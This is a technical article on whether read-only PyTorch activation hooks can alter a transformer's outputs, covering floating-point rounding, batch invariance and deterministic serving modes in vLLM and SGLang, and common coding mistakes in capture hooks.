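# Can a read-only activation hook change a transformer's output? Numerical side effects and how to test for them

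## What a hook does and how reading could alter the result

A transformer language model predicts text through a long series of arithmetic steps. Software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. One run from input tokens to logits is a forward pass. During the pass, each layer of the model produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Interpretability researchers study activations to find the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including activation probes, which detect high-stakes conversations with far less compute than a second language model would need.

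Many open models run in PyTorch, a Python library, and users usually read their activations with a forward hook. This is a function that the user attaches to one part of the model and that PyTorch calls whenever that part runs. A hook that only copies numbers out usually leaves the logits unchanged, but there are exceptions. Anyone who publishes a claim that an activation caused some output therefore needs to know whether the model would have given the same output without the hook.

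### Modules, tensors and a five-line hook

A PyTorch model consists of modules. *Modules* (2026), an introductory note in PyTorch's documentation, describes a module as a building block that packages state with computation. The state is mostly parameters, the numbers learned in training, and the computation is a function named `forward()`, which turns an input into an output. Modules can contain other modules. A transformer is a module that contains a stack of layers, and a typical layer contains an attention module, which combines information from different token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

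Modules usually pass data to each other as tensors, which are arrays of numbers that all have the same format, or dtype. If a model uses 4,096 numbers per token and the prompt has 10 tokens, each layer's output is a tensor of shape 1 × 10 × 4,096. The 1 is the batch size, the number of prompts that go through the model together.

The following hook records what one MLP produces:

```python
captured = []
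def save_output(module, inputs, output):
    captured.append(output.detach().clone())
handle = model.layers[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
logits = model(tokens)
```

The second and third lines define the hook. In it, `detach()` disconnects the output from the record PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, which doesn't matter here because the model isn't being trained, and `clone()` copies the numbers into new memory. The fourth line attaches the function to the MLP of the sixth layer (Python counts from zero, and the names vary by model). The last line runs a forward pass, during which PyTorch calls `save_output` once. Calling `handle.remove()` afterwards removes the hook.

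*PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, explains that when a program calls a module, PyTorch runs any pre-forward hooks, which can replace the input, then `forward()`, then the forward hooks. If a forward hook returns `None`, PyTorch keeps the module's output. Any other return value replaces that output, and the rest of the model computes with the replacement. The function above has no `return` statement, so it returns `None`.

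PyTorch has no separate type of hook restricted to reading. The reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes a global variant, which attaches one function to every module at once, and its signature allows the hook to return "None or modified output". PyTorch intends this variant only for debugging and profiling. Global hooks run before the hooks on individual modules, so one left over from another tool can change what `save_output` records. A user's forum question, *Why not modify forward hook output?*, quotes older documentation telling programmers that "The hook should not modify the input or output." The current interface has dropped that instruction.

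A forward hook is also limited to results at module boundaries, as Yu and colleagues point out, so it can't read a value that `forward()` computes partway through and never passes to another module.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Copying an activation could change the result because of rounding. A GPU holds each activation as a floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a significand that holds the digits. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives the example of −192, which equals −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5, so the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the significand is 1.5. The significand of an ordinary number always starts with 1, so the format omits that digit and stores only the fraction after the point.

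The number of fraction bits in a floating-point format determines the gap between neighbouring values. With *p* fraction bits, values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ apart, and the gap doubles at every power of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

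Language models commonly run in bf16. It has as many exponent bits as fp32, so its range is nearly the same, but it is less precise than both fp32 and fp16.

When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, GPUs by default round it to the nearest one, or in a tie to the one whose last bit is 0 ("ties to even"). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on the number 1.00012. In fp32 the error is about 0.00000004. In fp16 and bf16 the number becomes exactly 1, because 1 is closer than the next value up.

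Now take 256, 1 and 1 and add them in bf16, rounding after each addition. Values just above 256 lie 2 apart, so 257 does not exist in this format and sits exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The fraction bits of 256 are 0000000 and those of 258 are 0000001. The tie therefore goes to 256, and the first 1 has had no effect. The second 1 meets the same fate. If the program adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to count:

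(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that how the numbers are grouped can affect the result. This can happen even with small numbers. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and get the same bits both times in fp32, but different last bits in bf16. Grouping can also change an fp32 sum. NVIDIA gives three fp32 numbers, slightly above 2, 1 and 8, whose sum is one last-place unit higher under one grouping than under the other.

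In practice, matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's arithmetic, are less affected by this than the bf16 example suggests. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that 16-bit multiplications typically keep their running sum in fp32 and round at the end, although some GPUs allow a few roundings along the way. In fp32, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 is 258 under either grouping. But if the program writes the running sum to memory as bf16 after the first addition and then reads it back, 257 becomes 256, and the final result in bf16 is also 256. The additions happen in the same order, and the result changes only because the intermediate value was stored in bf16. A hook that copies an intermediate value may require the program to store it this way.

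### Kernels, determinism and bitwise identity

A kernel is a program that carries out one or more operations on a GPU. PyTorch often has several kernels for the same operation, and they may add numbers in different orders. For a dot product of two four-element vectors, NVIDIA compares a loop, which computes ((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃) + a₄b₄, with a tree, which computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄). Both comply with IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, but they can give different answers, so two kernels may disagree even on a GPU that follows the standard. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* notes that the standard does not prescribe the order of the partial sums in a dot product and permits higher precision inside the calculation.

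Two tensors are *bitwise identical* if every element of one has the same bit pattern as the matching element of the other. This is much stricter than being close, and slightly stricter than being numerically equal, since +0 and −0 are equal but differ in the sign bit.

A program is *run-to-run deterministic* if it gives identical bits every time it runs on the same inputs in the same shapes. In Thinking Machines' September 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He multiplied two bf16 matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 elements, repeated the multiplication 1,000 times and found no difference from the first result. Rounding occurred throughout, but in the same places each time. Results that are identical on one GPU may not be identical on another. NVIDIA offers three levels of determinism for the summing routines in its CUDA Core Compute Libraries 3.1: no guarantee, consistent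 results on the same GPU (the default), and identical results across different GPUs, which takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems.

A program is *batch-invariant* if it gives identical bits for one input whatever else is in the batch. Giving the same results on every run does not make a program batch-invariant. Horace He multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669.25, and the discrepancy is the same each time the program runs on the same setup. The gap is this large largely because his inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so huge positive and negative products cancel and expose the rounding errors. Activations in a working model would normally show far smaller gaps. But the effect is not limited to such inputs, and PyTorch explicitly does not guarantee that the first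 element of a batched multiplication matches the same multiplication done alone.

### Two routes from a hook to the logits

IEEE (2019) states that, for the operations it specifies, the input data, the sequence of operations and the destination formats uniquely determine the numerical result. So if a hook has changed the logits of an otherwise deterministic model, then somewhere in the forward pass it has changed an operation's inputs, the order or choice of operations, or the format of a result.

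The first way a hook can alter the result is by changing the values that the hooked module passes on. A PyTorch example does this deliberately, using a linear layer with three inputs and three outputs. A pre-forward hook adds 1 to the input, and a forward hook adds the input to the output. Each visibly changes the result. After both hooks are removed, the printed output matches the original to four decimals, which is not enough to establish bitwise identity. A capture hook can change values by accident. For example, if someone converts an fp32 activation to bf16 to save space and returns the converted tensor out of habit, every later layer works from rounded numbers. A hook that returns `None` can also change the result if it overwrites memory that the model is using.

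The second route changes how the GPU executes the operations before or after the hook, without changing those values. Yu and colleagues built a capture tool, DMI-Lib, that uses its own operator in place of PyTorch's forward hooks. The operator copies a tensor and leaves the original unmodified, which rules out the first route by design. But the tensor must be in GPU memory, in the model's storage dtype, at the point of capture. If a compiler would otherwise merge the operations on either side into one kernel, the capture can cause an fp32 intermediate value to be converted to bf16 and back, as in the sum above.

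In tests on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, running on the serving engine vLLM, most capture points left the output bitwise identical. Capturing the queries and keys, two of the inputs to attention, changed the output in bf16 but not in fp32. A capture that modifies nothing can therefore alter the output. The fp32 result supports the rounding explanation, since writing an fp32 number to memory as fp32 loses no precision. The list of harmless capture points may not hold for other setups, because the tests covered one small model on one engine and a different compiler could merge different operations.

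A hook can also take the second route in other ways. A request for extra information may make the library select a different kernel, or the time spent on copying may change which requests a server puts in the same batch. The differences are usually tiny at first, but they can grow because generation feeds each chosen token back into the model. In one pair of bf16 runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under a rule that always picks the most likely token, the two answers diverge at that word. A change of system configuration caused this, with no hook involved, but a hook that changes where rounding happens could also change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

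A hook that only copies a tensor, like the five-line hook, should leave the output bits unchanged in eager mode if shapes are fixed and kernels are deterministic from run to run. In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operation as the Python code reaches it, without compiling operations together. The MLP's output is therefore already in memory in its storage dtype when `save_output` runs, so the copy forces no additional rounding. `clone()` copies those bits to new memory without doing arithmetic on them, and the next module receives the original tensor.

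The "should" is an inference from how eager execution works, and it depends on all the conditions. Without the hook, compiled code might never write the value to memory. If the shapes vary, the kernels may vary too. And if a kernel adds its terms in no fixed order, two runs can differ even without a hook.

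## Check first that the unhooked model reproduces itself

A model can give different results for the same prompt with no hook attached, so a difference between a hooked and an unhooked run doesn't by itself show that the hook changed the output. A control pair, which is two unhooked runs under the same conditions, tests for this. If the two runs differ, something other than a hook is changing the output, and it could also explain a later difference between a hooked and an unhooked run. If they match bit for bit, a later difference is evidence that the hook changed the output.

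Repeated runs of the same unhooked model often produce different outputs. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was 0, so the software always picked the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. The runs still produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. Someone who ran the model once with a harmless hook and once without would very likely have seen two different texts and blamed the hook.

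All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Two runs that stopped at that token would have matched about 98% of the time, so a control pair can easily match over a short stretch of text even though the model doesn't reproduce itself. Comparing logits is a much stricter test, because a small numerical difference changes the chosen token only where two candidates are nearly tied.

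In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several requests at once. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, the next usually followed almost immediately.

### Why unhooked runs disagree

A common explanation for differences between runs is the timing of parallel work. A GPU's many cores run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run, which may change the rounded sum. The cores do this with an operation called atomic addition, which guarantees that every result is included in the total but doesn't fix the order.

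Horace He accepts that atomic additions have this effect but argues that they don't explain why language models vary, because the usual forward pass contains none. The batch often has enough rows for each core to add up a whole row alone. When a kernel does split one sum among several cores, its programmers can fix the order in which the subtotals are combined. To add 100 numbers, five cores can each add 20, and a last step can add the five subtotals in a set order. This slows the kernel very little, so most neural network libraries work this way. Gond and colleagues also report that the kernels in a language model's forward pass don't use atomic additions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists the forward pass of all four of the library's attention implementations as deterministic.

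The usual forward pass is therefore run-to-run deterministic, but only for the same inputs in the same shapes. On a server, the shapes keep changing because serving engines such as vLLM use dynamic batching, which groups whatever requests are waiting, and the number of requests depends on traffic. Since the kernels are not batch-invariant, a request may get different bits in a batch of four than in a batch of forty. The number of other prompts matters because it affects how the kernels divide up the work. Their content makes no difference, as Gond and colleagues point out.

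A researcher who runs one prompt at a time in a local script avoids most of this. The problem returns if the unhooked run uses a batch size of 8 and the hooked run uses a batch size of 1, perhaps to save memory for the captured activations.

### How batch size changes the order of addition

Adding two tensors element by element gives the same bits at any batch size, at least with PyTorch's kernels, because each result depends on only two numbers. Reductions, which combine many numbers into one, can give different bits at different batch sizes. A transformer's main reductions are in RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. In each of them, the fastest way to divide the work among the GPU's cores depends on how many independent sums there are. The H100 GPUs that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores each.

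RMSNorm rescales the numbers that represent a token so that their typical size stays steady from layer to layer. For a token with numbers x₁ to xₙ and learned weights w₁ to wₙ, it computes

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The reduction is the sum of each token's squares. With 200 tokens in the batch, each core can compute the whole sum for at least one token. With 2,000 tokens, each core handles several tokens in turn, and the order of addition within each token stays the same. With only 4 tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel may split each token's squares among several cores and then add the subtotals. This groups the additions for the same token differently, which may change the last bit of the sum.

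Each output number in a matrix multiplication is a dot product, a sum over the dimension that the two matrices share, called K. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A 1,024 × 1,024 output cut into 128 × 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. The library may then use split-K, which also cuts the dot products into pieces along K, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the subtotals. The shapes of the matrices determine whether the library splits the dot products and into how many pieces.

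Batch size also affects which instructions the kernel uses. Tensor cores, the GPU's circuits for matrix arithmetic, process a whole tile per instruction, and instructions of different sizes may add numbers in different orders. If an instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has only 32, most of the work is wasted, so a fast library switches to a smaller instruction. Thinking Machines notes that for a single row, the fastest option is usually a kernel that doesn't use tensor cores.

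The difference of 1,669.25 in Horace He's single-row demonstration comes from the size of the partial sums. His input values are evenly spaced, so all 4,096 in the row lie close to −1,000, while each column of the other matrix rises from about −1,000 to about 1,000. The products therefore start near 1,000,000, pass through zero and end near −1,000,000. If a kernel adds them from first to last, the partial sum reaches about 1.02 billion at the halfway point, and the second half then cancels nearly all of it, leaving every final answer below two million.

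Between 2²⁹ (about 537 million) and 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), fp32 values are 2²⁹⁻²³ = 64 apart. Rounding can therefore put an addition whose result falls in this range off by up to 32, and more than half of the additions fall there in first-to-last order. A kernel that groups the additions differently produces different partial sums and therefore different rounding errors. The discrepancy of 1,669 is less than two millionths of the largest partial sum but roughly 0.1% or more of the final answer.

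Attention adds a further dependence on the length of the text. For each token, it compares a vector called a query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then uses the scores to take a weighted sum of vectors called values. The engine first processes the prompt many tokens at a time, which is called prefill, then generates new tokens one by one, which is called decode. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. During decode, each request has only one query, which leaves little work to run in parallel. Kernels therefore often use split-KV, which divides the keys and values among several cores. With 1,000 keys, a kernel that needs four pieces to fill the GPU gives each core 250. At another batch size it may need only two pieces of 500, which changes the grouping. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece regardless of load,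 for example 256, 256, 256 and 232.

The grouping can also depend on how much of a request's own text is already in the cache. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 keys and handles cached and new keys separately uses three blocks for 80 cached keys and two for 48 new ones, five in all. If all 128 keys are new, it uses four. Thinking Machines removed this difference by writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts.

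Engines create such situations when they process a long prompt in several chunks, a technique called chunked prefill. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the problem in SGLang, another serving engine. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive and a chunk can hold 8,192 tokens. The first chunk takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. If the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. If the first prompt had a different length, the cut would fall somewhere else. LMSYS changed SGLang to cut only at multiples of the piece size.

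Prefix caching can make two control runs differ even on a server with no other users. Many engines keep the KV cache of a finished request and reuse it for a new request that begins with the same text. If the researcher sends the same prompt twice, the first run may compute the whole prompt while the second reads most of it from the cache. The two runs then process tensors of different shapes, which can change the output slightly. If a hook was attached for the second run, the researcher could mistake this difference for an effect of the hook.

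Gond and colleagues checked which common operations give bit-identical results when the batch size changes, and which do so when only a token's position within the batch changes. Their table includes all-reduce, which adds up partial results when a model is split across several GPUs.

| Operation | Same bits at any batch size | Same bits at any position in a batch of fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library | No | Yes |
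| FlashAttention-3 without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| RMSNorm, default in vLLM and SGLang | No | Yes |
| All-reduce, ring method | No | No |
| All-reduce, tree method with fixed settings | Yes | Yes |
| All-reduce, multimem method (CUDA 13.0 or later) | Yes | Yes |

For a model on one GPU, keeping the batch size the same is usually enough to reproduce the output, even if the prompts change order. Thinking Machines mentions one exception, stream-K, a matrix multiplication method that splits different output tiles in different ways, so a prompt's position in the batch also matters.

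### Batch-invariant modes and their limits

Thinking Machines wrote replacement kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt produced the same text, but the kernels were slower than the standard ones. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens took 26 seconds in standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

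SGLang adopted the approach within weeks. LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. Normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for one kind of prompt, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The slowdown averaged 34% with the two faster attention implementations. The mode initially worked only on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and on at most two GPUs. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, also gives an example for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The mode still can't reuse cached text with FlashInfer, one of the main attention implementations. One user has reported to SGLang that a much larger model, with about 400 billion parameters in an 8-bit format on eight GPUs, changed its output between batch sizes 32 and 33 with the mode on.

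vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation onwards), where vLLM at first required 9.0, and on some AMD and Intel hardware. Its developers have validated several dozen models, from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3. For models spread over several GPUs, the mode doesn't yet cover all-reduce operations whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, though all the validated models meet that condition. The project's task list, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, has reuse of cached text and speculative decoding among the features it would be "nice to have".

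Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first implementation of batch invariance on several small models in *Batch-invariance*, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the implementation's developers had claimed success.

A later failure in vLLM's own tests shows that one missed operation can undo the guarantee. The test runs the same prompt twice at temperature 0 in batch-invariant mode, once with speculative decoding and once processing one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them together, here in batches of four. The two outputs should match, and they did in all 20 trials on A100 GPUs. On L4 GPUs they sometimes diverged, for example at token 33 or token 81.

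monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, traced the failure to two gaps. The final multiplication that produces the logits still used an ordinary kernel, and PyTorch's compiler had generated its own RMSNorm code, which bypassed the batch-invariant version. After the first repair the test still failed, and after both it passed consistently. monishver11 wrote these notes with the help of an AI model, and the explanation of why only the L4 was affected is guesswork, but the results of the two repairs support the diagnosis. vLLM's other tests had missed the problem because on this GPU they ran without the compiler.

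LLM-42, a prototype that Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and corrects their results afterwards. It generates a window of tokens, then runs them through the model again in a fixed-size batch, where the order of addition is always the same. It releases the tokens before the first mismatch between the two passes. At the mismatch, it keeps the token from the second pass, discards the rest of the window and continues from there. It also replaces the window's KV cache entries with those from the second pass.

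Only requests that need reproducible text go through this check. With one such request among 11, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows down every request in the batch. The prototype cannot share cached text between requests, and each check briefly delays all other requests. LLM-42 makes the text and the KV cache reproducible, but a hook that runs during the fast first pass would record activations whose last bits still depend on the batch.

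### When fixed shapes are not enough

Some programs vary from run to run even with the same inputs in the same shapes. One reason is that a few operations use atomic additions. In PyTorch, these include the GPU versions of `index_add_` and `scatter_add`, which add values into chosen positions of a tensor and which a custom layer might contain. LoRA, a method that adapts a model by adding small extra matrices, may be another case. According to vLLM's documentation, batch-invariant mode sums one step of the LoRA calculation in eight fixed pieces "instead of with atomics", which implies that the default kernel uses them. A control pair run on the base model would not reveal this. Several attention implementations are also nondeterministic in the backward pass, which computes gradients. This affects studies of gradients but not activations captured in the forward pass.

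Autotuning, in which a library times several algorithms and keeps the fastest, can also make results vary. PyTorch can autotune convolutions through NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which times the algorithms when a convolution receives a new input size and reuses the fastest for the rest of the process. The timings are noisy, so a new process on the same machine may choose a different algorithm. Two runs within one process would then agree, but an unhooked run and a hooked run in separate processes might not. Text-only transformers rarely contain convolutions, though the image encoders of multimodal models often do. NVIDIA also offers autotuning for matrix multiplications in cuBLASLt, a companion to cuBLAS, and a program that repeats the timing at every start could vary in the same way.

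Even without autotuning, cuBLAS guarantees identical bits only if both runs use the same CUDA toolkit version on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, according to NVIDIA's reference guide, *cuBLAS*. The guarantee also requires that only one CUDA stream (a queue of GPU work that can run at the same time as other streams) be active. With several active streams, cuBLAS may assign its routines different working memory, which can lead it to choose different implementations.

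The condition about streams matters for hooks because some capture code copies activations on a second stream to avoid delaying the model. NVIDIA attributes the variation to cuBLAS routines running in parallel streams, so a plain copy probably doesn't cause it, but using a second stream still puts the program outside the stated guarantee. The settings below restore that guarantee.

Memory layout can also matter. NVIDIA warns that one set of its matrix routines may return different bits for identical inputs if the leading dimension changes. The leading dimension is the distance in memory between the starts of consecutive rows or columns.

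### Settings to fix before testing a hook

For a PyTorch model in a local script, the following code removes the main sources of variation and then runs a control pair:

```python
import os
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"
import torch
from torch.nn.attention import sdpa_kernel, SDPBackend

torch.manual_seed(0)
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
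model.eval()

with torch.no_grad(), sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.FLASH_ATTENTION):
    first = model(tokens)
    second = model(tokens)
```

The second line fixes the layout of cuBLAS's working memory, which makes its results reproducible even with several active streams. It uses about 24 MiB of extra GPU memory and must run before the program starts using the GPU. `manual_seed` makes PyTorch generate the same sequence of random numbers on each run, and `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training.

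`use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic versions of its operations where it has them and raise an error where it has none. The error names the operation, so this is a quick way to find an unexpected atomic addition. PyTorch can't detect atomic additions inside another library's kernels, so the control pair is still necessary.

The `sdpa_kernel` line fixes the attention implementation. Without it, PyTorch chooses among four implementations at run time. Each is deterministic in the forward pass, but they add numbers in different orders, so their outputs don't match bit for bit. The example selects FlashAttention, but the test should use the same implementation as the real experiment. The line has no effect on a model that calls a separate attention library.

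These settings can change the output. For example, `use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` disables PyTorch's cuDNN attention, so a model that normally uses it will switch to another implementation. The hooked and unhooked runs must therefore use the same settings, and logits saved earlier without them are not a valid baseline for a hooked run that uses them.

The same code can run on tensors of different shapes. Both runs need the same prompts in the same batch, the same padding and dtype, and an empty KV cache at the start. The researcher should also record the GPU model and the versions of PyTorch, CUDA and cuBLAS. A software update can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, and sometimes it fixes a bug. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* describes a bug, introduced in CUDA 13.0 Update 2, that could produce wrong results in one special mode of matrix multiplication when the library used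 split-K.

On a serving engine, the simplest precaution is to send one request at a time and turn off prefix caching (`--disable-radix-cache` in SGLang). According to SGLang's FAQ, the results are then "mostly deterministic". If other requests must share the server, SGLang offers `--enable-deterministic-inference` and vLLM offers `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. These modes are especially useful here because a hook may itself change which requests share a batch. But they replace the engine's usual kernels, and on some GPUs vLLM's mode also turns off the compiler. A hook that leaves the output unchanged in such a mode could still change it in the engine's normal configuration.

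## Write the hook so that it leaves the model's tensors alone

Once a control pair matches bit for bit, the researcher can attach the hook. PyTorch gives a forward hook the model's own output tensor, not a copy, so one careless line can overwrite numbers that the next layer is about to read. In simplified form, a call to a hooked module works like this:

```python
result = module.forward(*inputs)
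for hook in forward_hooks:
    hook_result = hook(module, inputs, result)
    if hook_result is not None:
        result = hook_result
return result
```

PyTorch passes the module's output to the hook "as-is", so `output` inside the hook is the same tensor that the loop calls `result`. If the hook modifies that tensor in place, the module returns the altered tensor even though the hook returned `None`. When a module has several hooks, each one receives the output as the previous hook left it, so a faulty hook can also corrupt what the other hooks record.

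A hook can damage the inputs too. An older PyTorch reference page tells programmers that changing the input in place has no effect on `forward()`, because `forward()` has already run. That is true of the hooked module but not of the code around it. Many transformer layers contain a line like the following, where `h` is the residual stream, the running total to which each attention and MLP module adds its output:

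```python
h = h + mlp(norm(h))
```

Suppose a hook on `norm` writes to `inputs[0]`. `norm` has already computed its output from the correct values. But `inputs[0]` is `h`, which the model later adds to the MLP's output, so that sum is wrong.

### Accidental edits, return values and random numbers

The following hook is meant to record activations with their mean removed:

```python
def save_centred(module, inputs, output):
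    output -= output.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    captured.append(output.detach().clone())
```

The operator `-=` overwrites the tensor's existing memory, so the rest of the model also uses the centred values. Cloning the tensor on the next line doesn't help, because the original values have already been overwritten. Writing `output = output - output.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)` avoids the problem by creating a new tensor and assigning it to the local name `output`. Other in-place operations to look for are `+=` and `*=`, methods whose names end in an underscore, such as `clamp_()`, and assignments to part of a tensor, such as `output[:, 0] = 0`.

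Interpretability researchers use the same kind of edit on purpose. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package for studying how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, removes one MLP from GPT-2 small with a hook whose main line is `result[:] = 0`. This works because the hook has the model's own tensor. A line of this form in a capture hook also changes the model's computation, even if the change is unintentional.

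A hook can also change the output through a return value that its author didn't notice. This is easy to do in a one-line function:

```python
store = {}
mlp.register_forward_hook(
    lambda m, i, o: store.setdefault("mlp", o.detach().clone()))
```

A Python `lambda` always returns the value of its expression. The dictionary method `setdefault` stores a value if the key is new, then returns whatever the dictionary holds under that key. On the first forward pass, the hook returns the fresh clone, which has the same bits as the original output, so the logits don't change. On the second pass, the key already exists, so the hook returns the activation from the first prompt, and PyTorch uses it in place of the new one.

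A quick test can miss this. One forward pass won't reveal it, and neither will running the same prompt twice, because the old and new activations are then identical. The fault appears with a second, different prompt. If that prompt has a different length, the model will often stop with a shape error at the next addition. But PyTorch stretches a dimension of size 1 to fit (broadcasting), so during generation with a KV cache, a 10-token activation from prefill can be added to a one-token residual stream without an error, and the result has 10 positions.

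In-place methods cause a similar problem because they return the tensor they wrote to. For example, `lambda m, i, o: buffer.copy_(o)` copies each activation into a preallocated buffer and returns `buffer`. If the model runs in fp32 and the buffer is in bf16, the hook also rounds the model's activations. `captured.append(...)` is safe in a one-line hook because it returns `None`.

PyTorch used to raise an error whenever a forward hook returned a value. The forum post *Modify output forward hooks* quotes the source code that did this, from around version 1.1. The user who posted it was complaining, since the documentation already said that hooks could modify outputs. Current versions allow this, so an accidental return no longer produces an error.

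Some hooks write nothing and return nothing but still change the generated text. This one saves four tokens chosen at random:

```python
def save_four_tokens(module, inputs, output):
    picks = torch.randperm(output.shape[1], device=output.device)[:4]
    captured.append(output[:, picks].detach().clone())
```

`randperm` draws from the GPU's default random number generator, and the code that samples the next token usually does too. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the sampler picks "yes" when its random number is below 0.6. If the generator's next two numbers are 0.35 and 0.81, the sampler in the unhooked run gets 0.35 and picks "yes". In the hooked run, the hook uses 0.35, so the sampler gets 0.81 and picks "no". Real generators and samplers are more complicated, but a draw inside the hook shifts later draws in the same way.

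The logits of that forward pass are still correct. Later passes differ because the model is now continuing a different text. At temperature 0, the sampler draws no random numbers and the hook has no effect. The remedy is to choose the tokens before the run or to give the hook its own generator:

```python
gen = torch.Generator(device="cuda").manual_seed(1)
picks = torch.randperm(n, generator=gen, device="cuda")[:4]
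```

A hook that runs a small probe network on the activations may draw random numbers without an explicit call. PyTorch modules start in training mode, and in that mode a probe with dropout draws new random numbers on every run. PyTorch's *inference_mode* reference page states that this setting, which turns off gradient bookkeeping, does not switch a model to evaluation mode. The researcher needs to call `eval()` on the probe as well as on the model.

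### Which calls copy and which share memory

A capture hook often slices, reshapes or converts the output before saving it. Some of these calls copy the data into new memory. Others return a view, which is a second tensor object that shares the original's memory, and a few return the original object. The table is based on PyTorch's *Tensor Views* and the reference pages for the individual methods.

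| Call | Does the result have its own memory? |
|---|---|
| `output.clone()` | Always |
| `output[:, [0, 3]]` (indexing with a list, mask or tensor) | Always |
| `output.to(..., copy=True)` | Always |
| `output.to(...)` | Only if the dtype or device changes |
| `output.float()` | Only if `output` is not already fp32 |
| `output.cpu()` | Only if `output` is not already in CPU memory |
| `output.contiguous()` | Only if `output` is not already contiguous |
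| `output.reshape(...)`, `output.flatten()` | Sometimes |
| `output.detach()` | Never |
| `output.view(...)`, `transpose()`, `squeeze()`, `split()`, `chunk()` | Never |
| `output[:, -1]`, `output[0, 2:5]` (basic slicing) | Never |
| `output.numpy()` | Never |

A tensor is contiguous if its elements lie in memory in their natural order without gaps. Module outputs are usually contiguous, so `contiguous()` often returns the model's own tensor. `reshape()` and `flatten()` may copy the data or share the model's memory, depending on the memory layout, and PyTorch advises programmers not to rely on either behaviour.

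`detach()` cuts a tensor's link to the gradient record but doesn't copy its data. A contributor to the forum thread *What’s the difference between Tensor.clone.detach()* measured GPU memory with a 10,000 × 10,000 fp32 matrix, which takes up 0.4 GB. Calling `detach()` left the total at 0.4 GB, while `clone()` raised it to 0.7 GB (two matrices of 0.37 GB each, rounded).

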